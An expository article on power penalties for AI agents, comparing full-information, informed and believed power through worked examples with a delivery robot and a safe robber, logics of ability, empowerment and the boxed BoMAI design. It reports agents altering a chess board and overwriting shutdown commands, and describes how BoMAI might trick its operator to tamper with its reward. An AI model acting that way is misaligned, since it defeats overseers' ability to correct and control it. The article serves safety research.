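# Believed power and actual power as targets of a penalty on an AI agent's power

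## What a power penalty is and why the agent's beliefs matter

A power penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward when one of its actions changes or raises its power. Power here means how well the agent could do, on average, at a wide range of goals from its present situation. The idea comes from AI safety researchers, who worry that an agent with a badly written goal will gather resources and access that nobody meant it to have.

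Applying such a penalty requires measuring how much power the agent has, and that can depend on what the agent knows. Suppose a robber is standing in front of a safe. Nothing stops him from typing the code that would open it, but he doesn't know the code. In *Constructive Knowledge* (2007), the computer scientists Jamroga and Ågotnes say he does not have the power to open the safe, because ability requires enough knowledge to identify a plan that works as well as enough control to carry it out. Yet a working plan exists, and the robber knows that one does. Now suppose he reached the safe by slipping into the vault when a guard left it open for a minute. If the penalty counts every plan that would work, his power jumps when he enters the vault, but if it counts only plans he could identify, his power hardly changes until he learns the code.

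### Why designers might penalize power

Very different goals call for the same means. A program that proves theorems and a program that sells shoes both do better with more money and computing time, and both fail if someone switches them off. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, an idea that Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom did most to spread. Alexander Turner, whose doctoral work supplies much of the theory of power penalties, retells a thought experiment of Marvin Minsky's in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A machine whose only goal is to prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computing hardware, because more hardware raises its chance of success. It does this without ill will, because its designers left everything else out of its goal.

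In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner explained why he saw power as central to the problem. Optimizing hard for a slightly wrong goal should give somewhat disappointing results, but that alone does not explain why the results might be catastrophic. An agent taking control away from people would explain it. A penalty on power therefore appeals to designers who doubt they can write down everything they care about, since it discourages one broad class of bad plans without requiring them to list the plans.

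Philosophers dispute how strong the tendency to seek power is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats one option as more powerful than another when it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He proves that an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely than not to choose the option whose range strictly includes the other's. Survival fits this pattern because a destroyed agent has only one future. Free information also fits, because an agent that learns something can still act as it would have in ignorance and may be able to do better. Money, energy and computing power fit too, but only under more idealized assumptions.

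Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney shows that many such options cannot be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals, and he thinks the theory is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He also mentions two sceptics. J. Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent goals but does not count power among them, and David Thorstad argues that the existing theorems do not support fears of catastrophe.

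Experiments provide more concrete but narrower evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes reports of AI agents that sometimes altered the board when playing chess against a strong program, especially after being told that they could not win by normal play, and of models that sometimes overwrote a command to shut themselves down. These agents evaded particular limits during particular tasks, which does not show that they seek resources in general. But a designer can have good reason to want a penalty without assuming that they do, as long as there is a fair chance that an agent's goal is wrong and that more power would help the agent pursue it.

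### Reward, plans and attainable value

Most work on power penalties uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards. The example of a delivery robot is enough to introduce these terms.

The robot has to carry a parcel to a building's front desk. A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot stands, what it holds and which doors are locked. An *action* is what the robot does in one step, such as moving, taking an object or waiting. The *reward* is a number the designers assign to what happens, here 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, so a delivery four steps away is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. A *plan*, which the technical literature calls a policy, assigns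 an action to every state the robot might reach.

Now a caretaker offers the robot a key card and will leave if the robot doesn't take it immediately. The card opens a gate on a shortcut to the desk. With the card, the delivery takes three steps and is worth 0.73, so a robot whose only objective is to deliver the parcel takes it.

The card also changes what else the robot could do. Consider two auxiliary goals, which nobody has asked the robot to pursue and which serve only to measure its power: reaching the workshop and reaching the loading dock. The *attainable value* of a goal is the discounted reward the robot could expect if it pursued that goal from now on. The card opens the workshop's near door, two steps away, so the workshop goal has an attainable value of 0.81 with the card. Without it, the robot must go round by the yard, which takes ten steps and lowers the value to 0.35. The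 dock is two steps away in either case, so its attainable value is always 0.81. Averaged over the two goals, the robot's power is 0.81 if it takes the card and 0.58 if it stands still and lets the caretaker go.

### The general form of the penalty

A power penalty turns that difference into a cost:

$$\text{penalized reward} = \text{task reward} - \lambda \times \left|\,\text{power after the action} - \text{power after doing nothing}\,\right|$$

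The designers choose the weight λ. At λ = 0.5, the robot's penalty for taking the card is about 0.12, more than the 0.07 it would gain from the shortcut, so it declines the offer (leaving aside small penalties for ordinary movement). At any weight below about 0.32, it accepts. Turner loosely interprets λ as the designers' doubt about whether they specified the task correctly. He also told AXRP that he expected competition to push λ down, because if a weaker penalty makes an agent more useful, each firm has a motive to lower it a little further.

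The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized as much for losing power as for gaining it. A designer who worries only about gains could drop the bars, but the agent may then have reason to tamper with its own abilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) gives roughly this reason for keeping absolute changes in attainable utility preservation (AUP), Turner's method of penalizing changes in attainable value for a set of auxiliary goals. AUP also takes the absolute change for each goal before summing, so a gain on one goal cannot cancel a loss on another.

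The second term inside the bars is the do-nothing baseline. Researchers who study the side effects of AI agents use it widely, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they use it to measure an agent's impact, not how well it performs. If the penalty instead compared the robot's power with what it had at the start, the robot would be penalized for changes it did not cause. For example, it would be penalized when a porter locks the loading dock at six, so it might try to stop the porter.

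The baseline could instead be a world in which the robot had never acted. Turner illustrates the problem with this baseline using a robot that is rewarded for rescuing discarded items. The robot saves a vase, collects the reward and then throws the vase away, because the vase is broken in the baseline world and the penalty grows for as long as it stays intact. Turner's solution is to compare acting now with waiting now at each step, so that waiting is never penalized. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the same stepwise baseline.

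Measuring the penalty against doing nothing also has faults. In an example that AXRP host Daniel Filan took from Victoria Krakovna's work, an agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will wreck the room unless the agent closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a wrecked room, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized. Turner had no clean fix. Some environments have no neutral action, because the agent is always moving and closing off options. He tentatively suggested that a good do-nothing policy keeps the agent able to serve whatever goals its designers might give it later.

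The penalty also shrinks if the robot could still take the card later. If the caretaker held out the card for one more step, the robot could wait, then take it and reach the workshop in three steps instead of two. The measured difference in power would fall from 0.23 to 0.04, and a robot with λ = 0.5 would take the card after all. Turner addresses this by having the agent imagine several idle steps after each option before comparing its power. By the end of those steps in the do-nothing branch, the caretaker has left and the robot can no longer take the card.

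### Where beliefs enter

The figures for the robot came from the true floor plan and the best routes through it. The robot may have neither.

The robot may have a faulty *world model*, its internal account of its situation and of what its actions would cause. Suppose it thinks the card opens the shortcut gate and nothing else. It then expects a ten-step trip to the workshop with or without the card, so it sees no change in its power. If the penalty uses the robot's own estimates, the card adds no penalty.

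A robot that understands cards and doors perfectly can still be wrong about their present state. For example, the caretaker may have cancelled this card yesterday, and the robot cannot tell a working card from a cancelled one. The robber has the same problem. He understands safes well enough, but the vault looks the same to him whatever the code is.

An agent with a correct model and a correct reading of the state still has to find the plan. Chess players see the whole board and know all the rules, but they often miss wins. Turner used chess on AXRP to illustrate his measure of power. Under this measure, two poor players can each have the power to win, because each could beat such a weak opponent by playing optimally. The definition is sensible, but it counts moves that the players will never find.

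The baseline adds a second estimate that can be wrong. The penalty depends on the difference between the agent's power if it acts and its power if it waits. The agent can observe only one of these outcomes, so at least one of the two values is always a forecast of something that did not happen.

Much of the formal theory sets these problems aside. Turner's theorems in the work he discussed on AXRP concern optimal plans in environments where the agent observes the full state, and he said there that this is one reason not to draw large conclusions about real-world risk from that work alone. If such an agent also knows how its actions work and how to find the best plan, the power it believes it has equals the power it actually has. The two differ only when one of these assumptions fails, as happens for any agent that works outside a small simulation.

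### Who computes the penalty, and when

An agent can compute the penalty itself while it plans. For each action it considers, it uses its world model to predict its attainable values after that action and after doing nothing, then lowers the action's score based on the difference before choosing. Any error in these predictions therefore affects the penalty. Instructing the agent to penalize *actual* power would not by itself change this, since the agent would still have to use its own best estimate. Turner's early experiments in small grid worlds removed part of the problem by giving the planning agents perfect models of how their actions worked, but the agents still relied on attainable values learned by trial and error.

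Alternatively, designers can compute the penalty during training and build it into the reward the agent learns from. In later experiments, Turner and his colleagues trained a separate neural network for a million steps to estimate the attainable value of one auxiliary goal. They then froze that network and used it to penalize the agent for another 3.9 million training steps. An agent trained this way need not represent its own power at all, because it can simply learn behavior that scores well under a measure computed outside it.

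That measurement can also be wrong, and Turner describes the learned values as a stand-in for the optimal ones. But the errors come from the designers' method of measurement, and designers may have information that the agent lacks, such as the source code of its training simulator. They could even use that access to estimate the agent's beliefs and penalize the power it believes it has. So when a penalty is computed doesn't determine whether it measures believed or actual power, although an agent that plans using only its own model has little choice but to measure believed power.

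Designers must choose which kind of power to penalize. *Full-information power* is what the best possible plans would achieve in the true environment, whether or not the agent could find them. *Informed power* is what the agent would actually achieve, averaged over goals, with the plans it would choose given what it knows and how it reasons. *Believed power* is what the agent expects its best plans to achieve according to its own world model. For the robot that underrates its key card, a penalty on full-information power applies to holding the card from the start. A penalty on either of the other two doesn't apply to the card as long as the robot would go round by the yard, which may be only until it tries the card on the workshop door.

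## Formal definitions of power relative to what an agent knows

Full-information, informed and believed power are numerical measures of how well an agent could do. Logicians have studied a simpler case, in which an agent either can or cannot bring something about. Their definitions need no arithmetic and make the role of the agent's knowledge easier to see.

### What the robber can and cannot do

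Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) in 1997 as a formal language for describing what agents can achieve. Its central expression, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩φ, means that agent *a* has a plan that makes φ true whatever the other agents do. The original logic assumes that agents always see the full state, so a plan can specify a different action for every state.

This assumption overstates what the robber can do. Jamroga and Ågotnes reduce his story to five states. In the starting state, there is no code yet. The banker then sets the code to 0 or 1 and walks away, which leads to one of two states that look the same to the robber. He types a digit, and either the safe opens or the vault door shuts and jails him. Under the rules of ATL, the robber can open the safe because there is a plan that would succeed, which is to wait, then type 0 if the code is 0 and 1 if the code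 is 1. He cannot follow this plan because he doesn't know the code.

Adding knowledge to the language does not by itself rule out the impossible plan. Van der Hoek and Wooldridge added knowledge by linking the states that an agent cannot tell apart. An agent knows a statement if that statement is true in every state linked to the actual one. Under this definition, the robber knows that he can open the safe, because the impossible plan works whichever code the banker chose.

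Most logicians therefore admit only executable plans, which prescribe the same action in states the agent cannot tell apart. For an executable plan *s*, *s(q)* must equal *s(q′)* whenever states *q* and *q′* look the same to the agent. Maubert, Pinchinat and Bozzelli (2013), in *The Complexity of Synthesizing Uniform Strategies*, point out that all the extra difficulty of games with hidden information comes from this restriction. Before the banker sets the code, the robber has no executable plan that is sure to open the safe, since "type 0" fails if the banker picks 1.

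Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087 and left. The plan "type 23087, regardless of anything" is executable, since it prescribes the same action whatever the code is, and it works. If ability requires only an executable plan that works from the actual state, the robber can open the safe. Jamroga and Ågotnes note that, oddly, the robber in the two-code version has no winning plan at the start but has one a moment later. He has learned nothing, but the banker has chosen a code, which makes one of the robber's blind guesses correct. A measure of power based on this definition would rise when the banker chooses, although a do-nothing baseline would cancel the rise, because it happens whatever the robber does.

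A stricter definition requires one executable plan that works from every state the robber cannot rule out. He has no such plan until he learns the code.

### Objective and subjective ability

Bulling and Jamroga (2013), in *Comparing variants of strategic ability*, call these two kinds of ability objective and subjective. Their definitions differ only in the starting points from which a plan has to succeed:

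- An agent in state *q* has the *objective ability* to achieve φ if it has an executable plan that achieves φ in every course of events that could follow from *q*.
- It has the *subjective ability* to achieve φ if it has an executable plan that achieves φ in every course of events that could follow from *q* or from any state it cannot tell apart from *q*.

A garbage-collecting robot that runs its manufacturer's program has objective ability without subjective ability, because it can carry out a good plan that it could not have identified on its own. The same is true of a company that needs consultants to work out its production plan.

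Bulling and Jamroga also give an example in which the robot picks its own actions. Two robots push a carriage around a circular track with three positions, numbered 0 to 2. They push from opposite sides, so the carriage moves only when one pushes and the other waits. Robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2. The carriage starts at position 0, and Robot 1's goal is to keep it from ever being at position 2. Pushing at 0 and 2 and waiting at 1 is an executable plan that is certain to succeed from position 0. But Robot 1 can't rule out that the carriage is already at position 2, in which case the goal has already failed. Robot 1 therefore has the objective ability to keep the carriage away from position 2, but not the subjective ability.

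An agent can have subjective ability even if its plan includes learning something it doesn't yet know. Suppose the two robots want to bring the carriage to position 1 and keep it there. If they can respond only to what they see at the moment, they have no plan that works, even objectively. If they remember what they have seen, one of them can push for three steps while the other waits. Both then know exactly where the carriage is, and they can take it to position 1 and stop. Likewise, a robber who knows that the banker keeps the code in a diary, and who can get at the diary, already has the subjective ability to open the safe, even though he hasn't read the code yet.

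The two definitions leave room for a state in between, which describes the robber during the banker's lunch. He knows that an executable winning plan exists, because for each possible code there is the plan of typing that code. He doesn't know which plan it is. The difference lies in the order of two phrases:

- *Knowing that a winning plan exists:* for every state the agent cannot rule out, there is an executable plan that works from that state.
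- *Knowing which plan wins:* there is one executable plan that works from every state the agent cannot rule out.

Philosophers call it *de dicto* knowledge when an agent knows that a winning plan exists, and *de re* knowledge when it knows which plan wins. An agent that knows which plan wins also knows that one exists, and an agent that knows one exists does have one, but neither inference works in reverse.

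Logicians have not settled on one interpretation of ability. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*, by Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, lists subjective, objective and common-knowledge interpretations as possible choices. In *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information*, Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski (2017) prefer the subjective interpretation because it suits games such as bridge, where a player wants a strategy that wins against every hand the opponents might hold. They interpret the original perfect-information kind of ability as what an agent might achieve if it could make "lucky guesses along the way".

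That reading is still useful as an upper bound, because an agent that could not reach a goal even with lucky guesses cannot reach it without them. The bound is also much faster to compute. Checking ability under perfect information takes time proportional to the size of the model, while checking subjective ability is NP-hard, and no fast general method is known for NP-hard problems. A designer might favor full-information power for similar reasons, since it never understates what an agent can do and doesn't require working out what the agent knows.

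### Abilities that an agent only believes it has

In all of these logics, the states that an agent cannot rule out include the actual one, because "cannot tell apart" is an equivalence relation and so links every state to itself. The agents in these models can therefore lack information, but they cannot hold false beliefs. A plan that works from every state the agent cannot rule out must also work from the actual state, so subjective ability implies objective ability.

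Real agents make mistakes, and some logicians allow for this. Maubert and colleagues allow relations that are not equivalences, partly to represent which situations an agent finds plausible. Tao and Zhang (2025), in *Logic of Knowledge and Cognitive Ability*, give each agent a knowledge relation that always includes the actual state and a separate "cognition" relation that represents what the agent takes in through its sensors. Because sensors can fail, the cognition relation may leave out the actual state. Tao and Zhang define ability by cognition, so an agent is able to bring about φ if some action leads to φ in every state that its cognition leaves open. If a self-driving car's sensors mistake a stopped school bus for a parked van, the car may count as able to drive past safely. If its cognition relation excludes every state, the car counts as able to do anything, because no state is left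 in which an action could fail.

This can go wrong even when most of the agent's information is right. *The Logic of Doxastic Strategies* (Jiang and Naumov, 2023) describes an American Patriot battery that tried to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on 25 February 1991. The radar measured the Scud's position and velocity correctly, and the Patriot was capable of hitting it. But the system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using a slightly rounded value of 0.1. After more than 100 hours of running, the clocks of the radar and the launcher differed by about 0.34 seconds, and a Scud travels over 500 metres in that time. The Patriot therefore aimed at the wrong place, and the Scud killed 28 soldiers.

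Jiang and Naumov call a plan that an agent believes will work a *doxastic strategy*. Given the data an agent has and the part of those data it trusts, a plan qualifies if it succeeds in every state that fits the data and in which the trusted data are trustworthy. At Dhahran the time reading was wrong, so the definition did not require the Patriot's plan to succeed in the actual state. The plan therefore qualified even though it failed. Belief in this logic becomes knowledge, which guarantees truth, only when the agent trusts none of its data. The Patriot correctly believed that it had a way to destroy the Scud but was wrong about which way, as the robber is if someone gives him a false code.

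Objective ability doesn't show what an agent would achieve, because it can include a plan that the agent would never choose. *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems* (2022) compares plans that respond to the true situation with plans that respond to an agent's beliefs, and scores both by what really happens. In one example, a car with badly broken colour perception believes whatever its sensors report. Some belief-based plan is still dominant, meaning roughly that no other plan does better, but a car that acted on its beliefs would have no reason to choose it. Finding out what an agent would achieve therefore requires identifying the plan its beliefs would lead it to choose, then working out what that plan does in the real world.

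### Three graded measures

In these logics, an agent either has an ability or lacks it, and a single possible failure means it lacks it. A robber who is 90% sure of a safe's code therefore has no subjective ability to open it, just like a robber who has no idea what the code is. A penalty on power has to be different for these two robbers, so it must be based on average success rather than guaranteed success.

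Let *M* be the true environment, including facts the agent cannot see, such as the code. Let *b* be the agent's belief, which assigns probabilities to the environments that the agent might be in. For an executable plan π and a goal *g*, let *V*(π, *M*, *g*) be the discounted reward that the agent could expect for *g* if it followed π in *M*. An agent's **full-information power** is

$$P_{\text{full}}(M) = \operatorname{avg}_{g}\; \max_{\pi}\; V(\pi, M, g)$$

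For each goal, one finds the plan that does best in the true environment, takes its value, and averages over the goals. The agent's belief does not appear in the formula. **Believed power** depends on that belief and leaves out the true environment:

$$P_{\text{bel}}(b) = \operatorname{avg}_{g}\; \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{M' \sim b}\left[V(\pi, M', g)\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over the environments *M′* that the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities under *b*. The agent looks for the plan with the highest average and expects that value. **Informed power** uses the true environment and the belief together:

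$$P_{\text{inf}}(M, b) = \operatorname{avg}_{g}\; V(\pi_{b,g}, M, g)$$

Here π with the subscripts *b* and *g* is the plan that looks best for goal *g* under belief *b*. The agent picks the plan based on its belief, but the true environment determines what the plan achieves.

The last formula assumes that the agent reasons perfectly from its beliefs. For an agent that doesn't, like the chess player who misses a win, π should be the plan that its actual reasoning would produce. Turner has similarly argued for counting only plans that an agent could find.

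A definition of power must also either allow or exclude plans that depend on events the agent cannot see when they happen. If the banker picks a new code at random after the robber has entered the vault, no executable plan can be sure of opening the safe, although a plan that reads the banker's mind could. The definitions above exclude such plans. A designer who wants the "lucky guesses" version can add them to full-information power, which can only raise it.

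### How the measures compare

Informed power never exceeds full-information power. For each goal, full-information power uses the best available plan, and the agent chooses from the same plans, so it can't do better, and averaging over goals preserves the order. The result holds whatever the agent believes and however well it reasons. The two measures are equal when the agent chooses a best plan for every goal, which it can do even if some of its beliefs are wrong, as when a delivery robot is mistaken about the colour of the loading dock.

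Believed power can be too low or too high. The delivery robot that underrates its key card has a believed power of 0.58 and a full-information power of 0.81. If the caretaker has cancelled the card but the robot is sure that it works, the robot's believed power is 0.81. Its full-information power is 0.58, because the best plan that would actually get it to the workshop is to go round by the yard at once. But the robot would first walk two steps to the near door, find it locked, walk back and only then take the ten-step route. This fourteen-step trip is worth 0.23, so the robot's informed power is 0.52, which is lower than both its full-information power and its believed power.

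These errors cancel out if the agent's probabilities are right on average. Imagine many situations in which an agent holds the same belief *b*, and suppose that each environment turns out to be the true one as often as *b* predicts. The average of its informed power over those situations is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M' \sim b}\left[P_{\text{inf}}(M', b)\right] = P_{\text{bel}}(b)$$

since both sides describe the average result of the same plans. An agent always regards its own probabilities as right in this sense, so by its own lights its informed power and its believed power have the same expected value. If designers tell a perfectly rational agent to estimate its informed power, it will report its believed power.

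Full-information power is different. An agent that does not know the code can still reason that one of its possible plans must be correct, and that an onlooker who knew the code would rate its power highly. Its expectation of its own full-information power is therefore at least as large as its believed power:

$$\mathbb{E}_{M' \sim b}\left[P_{\text{full}}(M')\right] - P_{\text{bel}}(b) \;\ge\; 0$$

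On the left, the agent can use the best plan for each environment. In the formula for believed power, it must choose one plan for each goal and use it in all the environments it cannot tell apart at the start, although the plan may depend on what the agent observes later. This single plan can't do better than plans chosen separately for each environment, and it often does much worse.

Decision theorists call the difference the *value of perfect information*. It is the gain the agent should expect from learning which environment it is in before choosing a plan. It depends only on the agent's belief, so it reflects the agent's uncertainty but not its mistakes. For example, it is zero for a robber who is certain of a false code.

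### A safe with ten codes

In an example small enough to calculate fully, the safe has ten possible codes and the robber gets one try. His only goal is to open the safe, which is worth 1.

| What the robber believes | Full-information power | Believed power | Informed power | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten codes are equally likely | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 on average | 0.9 |
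| 90% sure of the right code | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 90% sure of a wrong code | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Certain of the right code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Full-information power is 1 in every row, because typing the right code is always one of the robber's ten possible plans. When he has no idea of the code, all ten plans look equally good to him, and the definition of informed power does not determine which he picks. His informed power is 1 if he picks the right one and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.1.

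The two rows with 90% confidence differ only in informed power. Their believed power is the same because the robber is equally confident in both. If his confidence is well founded, he will be right nine times out of ten, so his informed power over many such safes will average 0.9, as he expects.

A five-digit code has 100,000 possible values. A robber who has no idea what the code is still has a full-information power of 1, but his believed power is 0.00001. The gap is very large whenever a short sequence of actions would work but the agent would have to find it among a great many others, as with a password.

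When the robber enters the open vault, his full-information power rises from 0 to 1, and his believed power rises from 0 to 0.1. If he then learns the code, his believed power rises to 1, while his full-information power stays at 1.

The size of these differences depends on the choice of goals. Suppose the robber can also walk away without typing anything, and a second goal, staying out of jail, is also worth 1. He can achieve that goal whatever he believes about the code. Averaged over both goals, the believed power of a robber with no idea of the code rises from 0.1 to 0.55, while his full-information power stays at 1. If most of the auxiliary goals are easy, the three measures will largely agree, and the designer may fail to notice that an agent has become much better at something difficult.

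### A published measure close to informed power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a measure that similarly separates predicted from actual results. It measures human power, which they want an AI system to increase and balance among individuals. For every goal a person might have, the AI system first simulates how well the person expects to do. From this it derives how the person would behave, allowing for habits and errors of reasoning. It then estimates how likely that behaviour is to reach the goal, given how others will actually act. Only this last estimate counts towards the person's power.

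The person's simulated expectation assumes that the AI system will take the worst action its past commitments allow, and is not meant to be a realistic belief. Heitzig and Potham chose this pessimism because it gives the system a reason to make commitments, for instance by labelling its buttons properly. They also add up goals instead of averaging them, and they raise each probability of success to an exponent greater than one so that reliable control counts for more. With an exponent of two, a person who can choose between two certain outcomes scores 2, and one who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, scores 1.

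Anyone who computes informed power in practice must use a model in place of the true environment *M*. Heitzig and Potham's AI system, for example, treats its own world model's prediction as the person's real chance of success. The designer of a penalty also needs a model of the environment, as well as a model of how the agent thinks.

### Empowerment

Some researchers measure power without mentioning goals. *Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. In symbols,

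$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S)$$

Here *A* is the agent's action, *S* is what it observes afterwards, and *I* is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the observation. The maximum is taken over all the ways the agent could randomize among its actions. An agent has high empowerment if it can produce many different observations and reliably choose among them.

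Suppose the robber has to type something, so that the only outcomes are an open safe and jail. If he knows the code, he can choose either outcome, and his empowerment is 1 bit. If all ten codes are equally likely, every code has the same 10% chance of opening the safe. An observer therefore can't infer anything about what he typed from the outcome, and his empowerment is 0 bits.

The difference comes from the probabilities that go into the calculation. In the terms of *Empowerment* (2013), an agent with no information about the state of the world can calculate only *context-free* empowerment, for which it averages the effects of each action over all states before taking the maximum. An agent that knows the state can calculate its empowerment there. To find the average for such an agent, one takes the maximum separately in each state *w* and averages afterwards, which is how *Why collective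 behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes the two quantities:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{context}} = \sum_{w} p(w)\, \max_{p(a \mid w)} I(S; A \mid w)$$

For the safe, this average is 1 bit, since the robber has 1 bit of influence under each of the ten codes. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) states that context-free empowerment never exceeds this average, and likens perfect information to calculating the agent's empowerment from an outside perspective. The same is true of believed and full-information power, where averaging before choosing also gives the lower figure. To reach the higher figure, the agent only needs to distinguish the states in which its actions have different effects, so the robber has to learn the code but nothing else about the vault.

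A robber who is 90% sure of a code falls in between. By his own estimate, typing his favourite code opens the safe with probability 0.9, and typing any other opens it with probability of about 0.01 (if he considers the other nine equally likely). He would calculate his empowerment as about 0.72 bits. Like his believed power, this figure is the same whether his favourite code is right or wrong. An outside observer who knows the code would calculate 1 bit in either case.

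Heitzig and Potham relate empowerment to power over goals for the case where the goals are the outcomes themselves. They show that, for a single choice by a fully rational agent, empowerment is at most the base-2 logarithm of the sum of the probabilities with which the agent could bring about each outcome. A robber who knows the code to a safe can bring about either the open safe or jail with certainty, so the bound is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. If he has no idea of the code, his probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9, which sum to 1 and give a bound of 0 bits. In both cases his empowerment equals the bound. If he is 90% confident that he knows the code, the bound is 0.92 bits, but his own estimate of his empowerment is 0.72 bits.

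When some outcomes matter to no goal, a person can have high empowerment but no ability to achieve their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an assistant that can give a person one of two kinds of control for three steps. A board of seven switches that affect none of the person's four goals provides 9 bits of empowerment. Controls that let the person achieve any of the four goals with certainty provide 3.70 bits, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment will choose the switches.

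Even without useless switches, the measures disagree fairly often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which every outcome was a goal someone might have and people chose the best action for each goal. They ranked the states separately by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with the person's power to achieve goals. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

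Their work also includes a counterpart to the robber with the wrong code. People using an interface with two goals achieve the one they want 90% of the time. Someone then swaps the interface's outcomes, and people keep using it as before. An observer of the outcomes gains 0.9 bits about which goal a person was pursuing, both before and after the swap, but the chance that people achieve their goals falls from 90% to zero. Similarly, the robber who is sure of a wrong code still has a full bit of real influence over the safe, because what he types decides whether it opens, but his informed power is 0.

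## The case for penalizing the power an agent believes it has

The main argument for penalizing believed power is that an agent's motive for gaining power depends only on how much power it expects to gain. A robber who is sure of the wrong code to a safe has as much reason to slip past the guard as one who is sure of the right code, because both expect to open the safe. The outcomes will differ, but neither robber can take that into account when he decides. If designers want to remove an agent's motive for gaining power, they should therefore base the penalty on the power the agent expects to gain.

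### Motives follow beliefs

Suppose a flaw in the delivery robot's reward gives it a second goal, visiting the workshop, besides delivering the parcel. If the robot knows that the key card opens the workshop's near door, the card raises the value of that second goal from 0.35 to 0.81, and a large enough penalty on the gain cancels the incentive to take the card. If it thinks the card opens only the shortcut gate, the second goal gives it no reason to take the card, so there is no incentive for a penalty to cancel. Designers who know the floor plan could still penalize the robot's full-information power. At λ = 0.5, that would add 0.12 to the penalty for taking the card, and the robot would learn to refuse the shortcut even though it wanted the card only to deliver the parcel.

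Turner similarly said on the AXRP podcast that an agent will not seek power if plans for gaining it are not "cognitively accessible" to the agent.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) gives the clearest worked example, a theoretical agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that is designed to have no use for power over the outside world. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages and types back replies and rewards. Its work is divided into episodes, and it chooses its actions only to maximize the reward in the current one. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn nothing. BoMAI can therefore affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. By then its rewards for the episode are fixed, so taking over the world would not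 increase them.

But as Cohen and colleagues point out, outside power must be useless to BoMAI, and BoMAI must also believe that it is. BoMAI learns its world model from experience, which may fit more than one model. The reward could be the number that the operator types, or it could be the number stored in the computer's memory. These two models make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Yet an agent that adopts the second has a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that changes the stored number. The room is the same in both cases, so whether the agent wants outside power depends on which model it believes.

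Cohen and colleagues try to give BoMAI the right belief by making it favour models that use little memory during an episode. A model that tracks how the outside world responds to BoMAI's actions needs more memory than one that treats the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, and an agent has no reason to influence a world it believes is frozen. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial probability by a number β between 0 and 1. As β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI will eventually use only "benign" models approaches 1. In a benign model, BoMAI's rewards don't depend on anything its actions cause outside the room during the episode.

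The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than the true one. In a later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) looked for evidence of this in ten simulated control tasks. For each task, they found the smallest neural network among the agents that performed better than the median. Tasks with two to four variables needed layers of 8 to 24 units, while the two tasks with 24 variables needed layers of 400 and 1,600. They call this evidence preliminary. It is also indirect, because they compared unrelated tasks instead of comparing one environment with a larger one that contains it.

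BoMAI supports the link between belief and motive, but it has no power penalty. Its design removes the agent's reason to use outside power without limiting its abilities. BoMAI could be confident that it can talk the operator into anything, and so believe it has great power over the outside world, yet have no motive to use that power. Believed power is an average over many goals, whereas an agent's motive depends on the goal it actually has. A penalty on believed power therefore tracks the motive only roughly, although designers who don't know what goal their agent has learned may have nothing better.

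### Examining its own abilities

Another argument is about how much the agent has to understand. Some methods for limiting side effects penalize physical changes to the world, so someone must decide which changes count and how much. Turner gives the example of an agent that rearranges stars nobody can reach, an enormous change that harms no one. He also imagines an agent in a maze where going north causes a tornado far away and going south causes a volcano to erupt. Any method that holds the agent responsible for all its physical effects will penalize it heavily whichever way it goes.

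Turner's answer is a conceptual version of AUP, which penalizes changes in the agent's own power and which he distinguishes from any particular formula. Neither rearranging unreachable stars nor a distant storm affects what the agent can do, so it can ignore both. Because the agent is examining its own abilities, it has much less need for a sensible way of describing the outside world. Turner expects an agent that makes paperclips under this penalty to improve its production process in narrow ways, without building many factories or copying itself. On AXRP, he suggested penalizing an agent for becoming far better able to achieve its main goal, but not for the widgets it actually makes.

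Believed power is easier to measure than full-information power. An agent can estimate its own abilities in whatever terms it already uses for planning, and it gets feedback on some of those estimates whenever it tries something. To measure full-information power, designers would have to describe the true environment and find the best plans in it.

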